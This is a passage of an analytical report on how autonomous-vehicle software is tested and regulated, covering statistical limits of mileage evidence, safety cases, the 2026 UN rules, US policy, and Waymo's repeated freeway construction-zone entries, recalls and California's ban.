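Testers can apply a standard from outside the company's rulebook by comparing the vehicle with a model of a careful human driver. They put both in the same situation, and the vehicle fails if it crashes where the modelled driver would not have. This comparison fits the British and UN standards of competent and careful driving, but people disagree about which driver to use. Hawkins and colleagues describe a public consultation by the UK Law Commission in which none of the three options won a majority: a competent and careful driver, a driver who causes no accidents, and a driver who is better than average.

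The test result also depends on numbers that someone has to choose, such as the modelled driver's response time. In the Cruise crash, a modelled driver who reacts to the Nissan hitting the pedestrian must respond within 2.1 seconds to avoid her, and Exponent's range for human responses was two to three seconds. With a response time of 2.0 seconds, the modelled driver avoids her and the Cruise car fails the test, but with 2.2 seconds the modelled driver also hits her and the car passes.

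Such a model is best suited to sudden conflicts, where the main question is how fast somebody can brake. It can't show whether a vehicle should enter a flooded road or pass a school bus. For those decisions, a company would have to ask people, ideally including some who don't work there.

### Replaying old scenarios after every change

In both the Cruise bus crash and Waymo's school bus recall, a software release had introduced the fault. Engineers guard against this by replaying old scenarios after every change, a practice called regression testing. It can reveal that an old fault has returned or that the new version fails where the old one succeeded.

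Other road users in a recording cannot react to the software being tested. If the new software brakes earlier than the old version did, the recorded car behind carries on as before and drives straight through the test vehicle. Engineers can replace the recorded cars with simulated drivers, but they then have to make assumptions about how those drivers behave.

Testers also need to sort the results by situation. In the invented bus-prediction example, the new version was better overall but had started to fail with school buses. A rule that no release may do worse than the previous one in any safety-critical category would have blocked it.

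Detecting a failure in a new software version requires few tests. If the new version fails in 10% of school bus encounters, 29 independent encounters give a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure. If it fails in 1%, the same chance requires 299 encounters. A simulator can produce that many in an afternoon, while a vehicle might have to drive a very long way to meet as many school buses.

### How many miles would be enough?

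Companies often point to the distance their vehicles have driven. If fatal crashes happen independently at an average rate of *r* per mile, the probability of none in *n* miles is $e^{-rn}$. The highest rate still compatible with a clean record, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

American roads have had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the figure that the research institute RAND used in a well-known calculation in 2016. Matching it requires

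$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

without a death. Waymo's fleet was driving about two million miles a week in late 2025, and at that pace 275 million miles takes more than two and a half years.

Vehicles that are safer than human drivers can easily fail this test. A fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of completing the distance without a death, and one with a tenth of the human rate has a 74% chance. A single death raises the distance needed for the same confidence to about 435 million miles, but it doesn't prove that the fleet is dangerous.

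Strictly, the miles are also evidence only about the software that drove them. Waymo's faulty August 2025 release was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. Miles from earlier versions are relevant if little has changed, but the fault in that release came from the part that had changed. Deaths are also a poor measure of specification failures, since nobody died in the flooded road or school bus incidents. More frequent events need fewer miles, and a company can rule out a rate above one per million miles by driving three million miles without one.

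Faults that need several conditions at once are much harder to find by driving. The Cruise bus crash needed three. Suppose each of three conditions is present in one mile in 1,000, independently of the others. All three then coincide once in a billion miles:

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000{,}000}$$

If a fault appears on average once every billion miles, a fleet must drive three billion miles to have a 95% chance of encountering it at least once. A fleet that has driven 275 million miles has a 76% chance of never having encountered it. But if the software contains 100 different faults this rare, one of them will appear about every 10 million miles, or every five weeks at Waymo's 2025 pace. A company can therefore keep having strange failures even when it is right that each one was exceptionally unlikely.

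Scenario tests can deliberately combine conditions that would otherwise coincide only by chance. If engineers list 20 conditions that may be present or absent, such as rain or a bus whose front section is hidden, there are over a million possible combinations. About 100 randomly chosen tests are almost certain to include every present-or-absent pattern for any three of those conditions. The tests will then reveal any fault that three listed conditions reliably trigger, but they will miss a fault that depends on a condition nobody listed.

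### The safety case

No single method is sufficient, so safety reviewers ask the company to explain how its evidence fits together. The company does this in a safety case, which is a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. UL 4600, an American standard from 2020, lists the topics that a safety case for an autonomous product should address. It requires an independent assessment but sets no pass mark for driving.

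The York guidance, last updated in July 2026, provides templates for the argument. The main claim is that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its working life. Developers divide this claim into one about driving inside the defined operating conditions and another about what happens outside them, then divide those further until evidence directly supports each one. They must also argue that the inputs are good enough, for instance that their list of hazardous situations is complete.

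For the school bus, the claim might be that the vehicle never passes an extended stop arm. A company could support it with 10,000 simulated encounters with buses. A good reviewer would ask how many included a second vehicle waiting behind the car, which other aims can make the planner move the car, and what happens if a remote agent gives the wrong answer. The safety case is useful because it gives the reviewer a specific claim to challenge. But the company writes it and wants it to succeed, and a long document can omit an important question even if every statement in it is true.

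The York method also has gaps that matter for robotaxis. It takes the definition of "sufficiently safe" as given, covers only work done before deployment, and focuses on a single system. A safety case that followed it exactly might not mention that 800 vehicles could request help at the same time.

### The UN's two regulations

The UN's vehicle standards forum has made the safety case the centre of its rules for automated driving. In June 2026 it agreed two texts with matching technical requirements. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the UN Regulation is binding on countries that apply it and is designed for those that approve vehicles before sale, such as Japan, South Korea and the members of the European Union. The Global Technical Regulation is a template that countries including the United States, China and Canada can adopt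 through their own rulemaking.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) reports that twelve parties, including the United States, China and the European Union, voted for the global template on June 24, and three abstained. The rules were expected to take effect in about a month, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The binding regulation will take longer because the formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated July 30, gives countries six months to object. The regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them do.

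Manufacturers will have to run an audited safety management system, show that their simulators are credible, submit a safety case, record driving data and report safety problems after release. The authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case, and regulators audit the manufacturer's scenarios to check that they cover reasonably foreseeable conditions.

The rules for driving itself are general. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes the draft global text as saying that the system "shall not cause a collision" and must try to reduce the severity of any collision it cannot avoid. The second requirement would have ruled out Uber's decision not to brake fully before an unavoidable crash. But the draft contained no numerical limits on performance, so each manufacturer still chooses and defends its own following distance or minimum gap.

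Some definitions are also unsettled. GlobalAutoRegs reports that in May an organisation called Sentient Futures proposed counting animals as road users. Some experts wondered whether vehicles would then have to respond to insects, and the group postponed the question. The group's successor meets in The Hague from December 7 to 11, 2026, and the agenda that GlobalAutoRegs published includes the safety case provisions.

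### The position in the United States

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and NHTSA checks compliance afterwards. None of those standards covers how an ADS should drive. On September 3, 2026, the US Department of Transportation announced a national strategy in which it promises the first "safety standards for automated vehicle competency" (*Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*). The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the strategy creates no binding obligations.

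The standards are at an early stage. A regulatory agenda entry published by the Office of Management and Budget describes a request for public comment on how to assess self-driving vehicles. NHTSA expects eventually to choose driving skills that it can test in an objective, practicable and repeatable way. In a letter quoted by Holland & Knight (2026), transport secretary Sean Duffy called for mandatory safety management systems. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026), the SELF DRIVE Act would expand NHTSA's authority over automated vehicles, but the House committee that passed this year's surface transport bill left it out.

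US law requires vehicle standards to be specific and objective, which suits testing whether a vehicle stays stopped until the stop arm folds back, but not whether it responds sensibly to a situation nobody listed. The UN approach uses a safety case, which can address unlisted situations, but two competent assessors may reach different conclusions about it.

### Who checks the intended behaviour?

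The company mostly decides for itself whether the intended behaviour is adequate. Hawkins and colleagues want an independent view on whether the safety requirements are adequate, but they expect it to come mainly from the system's developers and operators because those people understand the system. Under the UN rules, an outside authority will examine the company's reasoning but will not set the numerical values. In the United States, no federal official has to approve the intended behaviour before a vehicle drives on public roads. States can require permits, as California does, and NHTSA can investigate once something looks wrong.

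Tesla's rolling stops are a good argument for approval before release. An outside reviewer could have quickly objected to the written rule, but it was in use on public roads for 15 months before the recall. Reviewers can also represent people who bear the risk without being customers, such as cyclists and children getting off a bus. Safety groups generally want stricter evaluation before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026).

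The argument against approval is strongest for updates. Waymo finished installing its school bus repair less than three weeks after ordering it. If an authority had needed a month to approve the change, vehicles with the known fault would have kept meeting school buses. Delay could also lead to more deaths if the new vehicles drive better than people. Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, considers self-certification a structural advantage for the United States. Approval might also give false comfort. A reviewer of Waymo's August 2025 release would probably have seen a better prediction model and no change to the rules about buses.

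These objections apply more to approving every release than to reviewing the intended behaviour once. An authority could list a few dozen situations, including stop arms, police signals, floodwater, dark traffic lights and a person under the car. Each company would state what its vehicles should do in them, and the authority would approve or reject the answers. The company could then release software as often as it liked, provided each version passed tests on new variations of those situations. It could install an urgent repair first and submit the results afterwards. The variations would have to stay secret, or developers would tune their software to them. Like an engineer's list, the authority's would still omit situations that nobody foresaw, such as a pickup towed backwards at an angle, which nobody in 2023 would have thought to include.

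## Finding gaps on the road and judging the repair

Some gaps show up only when the vehicles are carrying passengers. Companies look for them in their driving data, police and school districts issue tickets, passengers and bystanders post videos, and regulators collect crash reports. Each of these sources misses some kinds of failure.

| Channel | What it finds well | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
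| Company monitoring | Hard braking, long stops, requests for help | A vehicle driving smoothly down a closed lane that its software classes as open |
| Tickets and complaints | Illegal driving near an officer or a camera | The same driving on an empty road |
| Video | Strange behaviour in front of people | The reason for the behaviour |
| Crash reports | Collisions, including minor ones | Everything that ends without a collision |

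Crash reports are the most systematic of these because NHTSA makes them mandatory. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces one about a February 2026 collision in Los Angeles between a Waymo vehicle slowing for a red light and a passenger car in the same lane. The report gives the speed (10 mph) and the outcome (property damage, no reported injuries), but the exact date and street are redacted.

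Waymo's most persistent gap of 2026 would not have appeared in crash reports. Between April and November, its vehicles entered closed freeway lanes at least 24 times without a reported collision. Waymo's Field Safety Committee began reviewing the first six incidents on April 20, the day after five of them happened.

### What a recall means when the remedy is software

A recall usually tells car owners that their vehicle needs a repair. After its vehicles hit the towed pickup, Waymo (2024) explained that it had instead used its recall notice to tell the public about an update it had already begun to install. Waymo owns all the affected vehicles, so it has no other owners to notify. The recall procedure is still designed for privately owned cars, and in a letter about the flood recall, NHTSA (2026) reminded Waymo to submit a draft of its letter to owners.

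A software recall follows the same formal steps as a recall for a faulty airbag. The company decides that a safety defect exists and files a recall report. NHTSA gives the recall a number, acknowledges it by letter, and asks for an amended report if the company has not described the remedy. The recall total includes every vehicle with the defective software, whether or not it has misbehaved. Waymo's June recall covered all 3,871 of its vehicles that could drive on freeways without a human, and the company put the share with the defect at 100%.

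A recall does not necessarily take vehicles off the road, and its date doesn't show when the repair happened. Waymo filed its recall over gates and chains six months after it began installing the new software. When it filed the freeway recall on June 17, 2026, it described the remedy only as software improvements and "additional operational protocols". An amended report of July 2 gave the details, including that Waymo had begun the update on June 16 and finished it on June 29. Few recalls of privately owned cars reach every vehicle, even given more than two weeks.

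### Four kinds of repair

A company can fix such a gap by changing the rule, the perception, or the map, or by restricting where the vehicle drives. Waymo did all four in response to the freeway entries, if its advance information about closures counts as part of the map.

| Repair | What Waymo did | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Change the rule | Gave construction zones more priority over other hazards, and made vehicles slow down when they might be in one | The vehicle does not recognise the zone |
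| Change the perception | Improved recognition of freeway construction zones | The signs or cones look unlike those the engineers used |
| Change the map | Improved how it identifies planned closures in advance | A crew closes a lane without notice, or moves the cones |
| Restrict the driving | Stopped or limited freeway trips in April, May and November | The trips resume |

Of these repairs, only a restriction can work within hours, and it is reliable while it lasts. But it moves trips onto ordinary streets, which have junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Changing a rule can prevent failures in places nobody has listed, if the vehicle recognises the situation. A map update is precise but soon goes out of date.

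Using several repairs together is sensible because each covers some of the others' weaknesses, but it makes the result harder to interpret. If the vehicles stop entering closed areas, nobody can tell whether they now respond correctly to cones or just no longer encounter closures that are missing from the map.

### Phoenix in April and the Bay Area in May

Waymo began offering freeway rides in November 2025, according to *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis* (2026). On April 11, 2026, one of its vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into a construction zone in Phoenix, and five more did so on April 19. Crews had planned these closures, so a complete and current list of closures could have kept the vehicles away. Waymo restricted freeway driving in the city until it introduced measures to improve "awareness and response to freeway closures".

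A month later, on May 18, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that separated an open lane from a closed one. The Washington Times (2026) quotes a passenger, Elliot Slade, as saying the vehicle "started freaking out" near a merge because the lanes were coming together. CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* links to a video report in which a Bay Area couple describe speeding through a construction zone with police behind them.

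Slade's account fits Waymo's suggestion that the software wrongly prioritised avoiding other hazards. The software may have assigned a higher penalty to cars merging from one side than to a row of cones on the other. But a passenger cannot tell whether the software recognised that the cones closed the lane.

Waymo stopped freeway trips the next day, decided on the recall on June 8 and began resuming the trips on June 25. Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* reports 13 entries in the two areas, with no collisions or injuries. The true number may be higher, because the committee also considered "other events" that the recall report does not describe.

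### Is the cause stated?

The recall report attributes the Bay Area entries to wrong priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the construction zone. A reviewer needs to know how much each contributed, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose vehicles approach closed lanes 1,000 times. The software fails to recognise 10 of the closures, and the vehicles enter all 10 lanes. It recognises the other 990, but the vehicles enter 40 of those lanes because avoiding something else takes priority.

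| Repair | Entries into unrecognised closures | Entries into recognised closures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Correct the priority | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Make recognition ten times better | 1 | 40 | 41 |
| Both | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Correcting the priority is by far the better single repair here, but improving recognition would be better if the 10 and the 40 were swapped. A large fall in entries could also hide the remaining fault. After correcting only the priority, the company could truthfully report an 80% improvement, even though its vehicles would still drive into every closure they failed to recognise.

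Waymo kept its vehicles off freeways in May "until the root causes could be identified and appropriately addressed". It then resumed freeway trips, so it presumably thought it had identified them. Yet the report's field for the cause is blank in both the June and July versions.

Engineers could separate the two faults by replaying the seven entries in simulation with the closed lane labelled by hand. If the vehicle still drives between the cones, its priorities are wrong, and if it stays out, the original fault was a failure to recognise the closure. A recall report could state the results in one sentence without revealing how the software works.

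### Does the repair go beyond the known examples?

The measures Waymo took after Phoenix may have worked for planned ramp closures, but they did not prevent the Bay Area entries. Besides the changes to priorities and recognition, the broader June remedy made remote assistance more available to vehicles that had already entered a construction zone. It also improved how vehicles respond to emergency vehicles when they detect that they may be in a construction zone.

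That last improvement is oddly narrow. On November 6, a Waymo vehicle on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol officers who were running a traffic break, a rolling roadblock that slows all lanes. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of the vehicle to make it slow down. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. No published account places this in a construction zone, so the improved response may never have applied. The general rule is not to pass police who are holding traffic back, wherever they are.

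Vehicles also began entering construction zones again. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) quotes from the report for the November recall, number 26E086. Vehicles entered construction zones at least eight more times between October 1 and November 6, when Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". On November 9, three vehicles entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

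The phrase "reduce exposure" suggests that the November 6 update kept vehicles away from known closures without changing how they respond to cones. If so, Waymo may simply not have known about the November 9 closure.

The date of that failure is somewhat uncertain. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) dates an entry by three vehicles on US Route 101 to November 5, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). There may have been two incidents, or one of the dates may be wrong. An entry on November 5 would not be evidence about an update installed the next day. Waymo's date of November 9 is more likely to be right for the later incident, because the company has the vehicles' logs and that date is less flattering to it. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on November 17, also places the Route 101 entry in the previous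 week.

Why the entries resumed in October is less clear. Eight occurred in 37 days that autumn, a rate that would have meant about 21 in the 98 days from June 25 to September 30, but the published accounts of the filing mention none in that period. Waymo was gradually resuming freeway trips over the summer, which explains some of the difference. A later software release may also have weakened the repair, or the vehicles may have started encountering new kinds of closure.

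New hardware is another possibility. The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covers 4,488 vehicles with fifth- and sixth-generation systems. Or Waymo may have started its count on October 1 and left out earlier cases. NHTSA could settle this by asking for the number of closures the vehicles encountered each month, the number they entered, and the software version in each case.

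### How much driving has tested the repair?

A period without entries after an update is evidence of improvement only if entries would otherwise have been likely. In the autumn there were 8 entries in 37 days, or about 0.22 a day. If entries happen independently at that rate, the formula for miles without a crash, applied to days, gives a 52% chance of three days without an entry even if the update did nothing. With the same daily amount of freeway driving, the chance of 14 days without an entry is about 5%.

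The entries were not independent, because vehicles with the same software tend to do the same thing at the same cones. Of the 24 known entries, 15 happened on just three days. If the eight autumn entries came from only four closures, the company would need about four weeks without an entry instead of two. The three entries on November 9 prove that the update was not sufficient, but they may all have come from one closure, so they don't prove that it was useless.

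Closures are a better unit than days or miles. Suppose a company reports that its vehicles approached closed lanes 3,000 times and never entered one. If the approaches are independent, the company can be 95% confident that its vehicles enter fewer than one closed lane in 1,000. But if ten vehicles passed each of 300 closures and all ten behaved alike, it can be 95% confident only that they enter fewer than one in 100.

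This evidence is harder to gather while driverless vehicles are off the freeways. Potter reports that Waymo is still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel. If a specialist takes over just before the cones, the vehicle doesn't enter the coned-off area, but Waymo can't observe what it would have done. Waymo would have to simulate the next few seconds and count each predicted entry as a failure.

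### California's order, and what would count as failure

On November 11, the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless vehicles from the state's freeways. The restriction covers both its passenger-carrying permit and its driverless testing permit, according to *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. It told KQED that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

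By the time the order became public on November 17, Waymo had also restricted its freeway trips in other states to "evaluate our performance" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). The changes affected Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as Waymo's two Californian freeway markets. Waymo filed the November recall two days later. Rivers reported on November 30 that the company still had no remedy beyond keeping the vehicles off freeways. The Californian ban and the pause elsewhere appear to remain in force in early December.

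Waymo told reporters that the episodes were "largely isolated incidents", but "isolated" poorly describes three vehicles making the same mistake on the same day, after two recall-related software updates. The episodes may still be rare compared with the number of freeway trips, which the company has not published alongside them.

The DMV will lift the order when Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. According to Potter, the agency wants proof that the system can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards, and it has given no timetable. It has not published a numerical standard for "reliably". Requiring that no vehicle ever enter a closed lane again would amount to a permanent ban, because no driver is perfect. But without a limit on such entries, Waymo can describe each new one as an exception.

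Waymo's decisions suggest that it may lack such a limit. It restricted freeway driving after five entries in one day in April and suspended it after seven in one day in May. In the autumn, eight entries over five weeks led to a software update but, as far as published accounts show, no suspension. Entries on separate days are arguably more worrying, because they are more likely to involve different closures.

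A better criterion would define what counts as entering a closure and set a limit on entries before the trips resume. For example, Waymo could agree to stop freeway driving if its vehicles enter two separate closures in any 3,000 they encounter. Continuing at speed after entering a closure could count as a more serious failure that stops the trips immediately. The figures are debatable, but choosing them in advance would prevent the company or the regulator from changing the limit after seeing the results.

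### Fewer crashes than human drivers

Waymo reports 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries. Potter describes both as Waymo's claims about its "rider-only miles", meaning those without a human driver. The calculation compares two rates:

$$\text{reduction} = 1 - \frac{\text{fleet crashes} / \text{fleet miles}}{\text{human crashes} / \text{human miles}}$$

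Finding a fair human crash rate for comparison is difficult. It should come from similar roads, because freeways have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, and it should count the same kinds of crash. Companies must report even minor collisions, while many people never report theirs to the police, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. But Waymo suspends its service in some storms and floods while people keep driving, which makes Waymo look safer.

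Still, the advantage is large enough to remain even if the benchmark is well off. If the benchmark put the human crash rate at twice its true value, the 82% reduction would shrink to 64%, and the 95% reduction to 90%. To erase the advantage, the benchmark would have to be 5.6 times too high for injuries and 20 times too high for serious crashes. Waymo's vehicles therefore probably injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do on the kinds of street where Waymo has driven most.

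The figure for serious crashes is less precise than it looks because such crashes are rare. If human drivers would have had 40 serious crashes over the same distance and the fleet had 2, that would be a 95% reduction. But such a small count can vary by chance, so the true reduction could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 99%. Deaths are rarer still, and Waymo has driven just over 200 million miles, too few to establish how its death rate compares with that of human drivers.

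The averages are also weak evidence about freeways, because freeway trips must make up a small share of Waymo's total miles. Waymo had carried passengers on freeways for only about a year when it stopped in November, and it had already paused for more than five weeks in May and June.

### How a safer fleet can still have a systematic gap

A fleet can crash much less than people and still handle one situation far worse. If each of the 24 known entries had a 1% chance of causing a serious crash, together they would add an expected 0.24 crashes. In the example above, this would raise the fleet's total from 2 to 2.24 and reduce its advantage from 95% to about 94%, a change too small to detect in the crash figures.

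The comparison looks very different for closed lanes alone. If Waymo's vehicles had met 5,000 closures, and human drivers entered one closure in 100,000, Waymo's vehicles would be 480 times as likely as a person to drive into one. Both inputs are invented, and the real ratio could be much smaller, since distracted and drunk drivers also crash into roadworks. But the ratio cannot be calculated from an average over all miles. Construction workers bear most of the risk from this gap, while passengers and other road users get most of the benefit of fewer crashes.

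California's order could do more harm than good if Waymo's vehicles are as much safer than human drivers on freeways as they appear to be on streets, because some passengers will take a car with a human driver instead. The evidence for freeways is thin, though, and the order leaves Waymo's street service running. A narrower restriction, such as a ban during the hours when crews usually close lanes, might have kept more of the safety benefit. But it would have relied on good advance information about closures, which the November 9 entries suggest Waymo did not have.

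The crash figures help in deciding whether the fleet should be on the road at all, but they do not show which gaps remain or whether a repair has closed one. A systematic gap is in one respect easier to deal with than human carelessness, because a correct repair can reach every vehicle within weeks, though an incorrect one can spread just as quickly.

### Who says what went wrong

Most explanations of these failures come from the companies themselves. Waymo explained its school bus recall, Cruise's chief executive explained the crash with the articulated bus, and Cruise hired Exponent to analyse the crash in which its car dragged a pedestrian. These accounts may well be accurate, since the companies have the logs and the engineers. But a company has a reason to describe a defect narrowly, because that leaves it less to repair.

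The NTSB offers a more independent account of the few cases it investigates, though its timeline of the Tempe crash also relied on Uber's data. It is now investigating Waymo's collision with a child in Santa Monica, and its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) already maps the paths of the vehicle and the child. The NTSB's final reports can take a year or more, and the company may replace the software several times before then.

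NHTSA could get useful answers sooner by demanding an amended report when a company leaves the cause blank, as it already does when the remedy is missing. It could also ask for evidence showing whether the software applied the wrong priority or failed to recognise the scene. If the company does not yet know the cause, writing "unknown" would be more informative than leaving the field empty, because regulators would then know that the repair is based on a guess.
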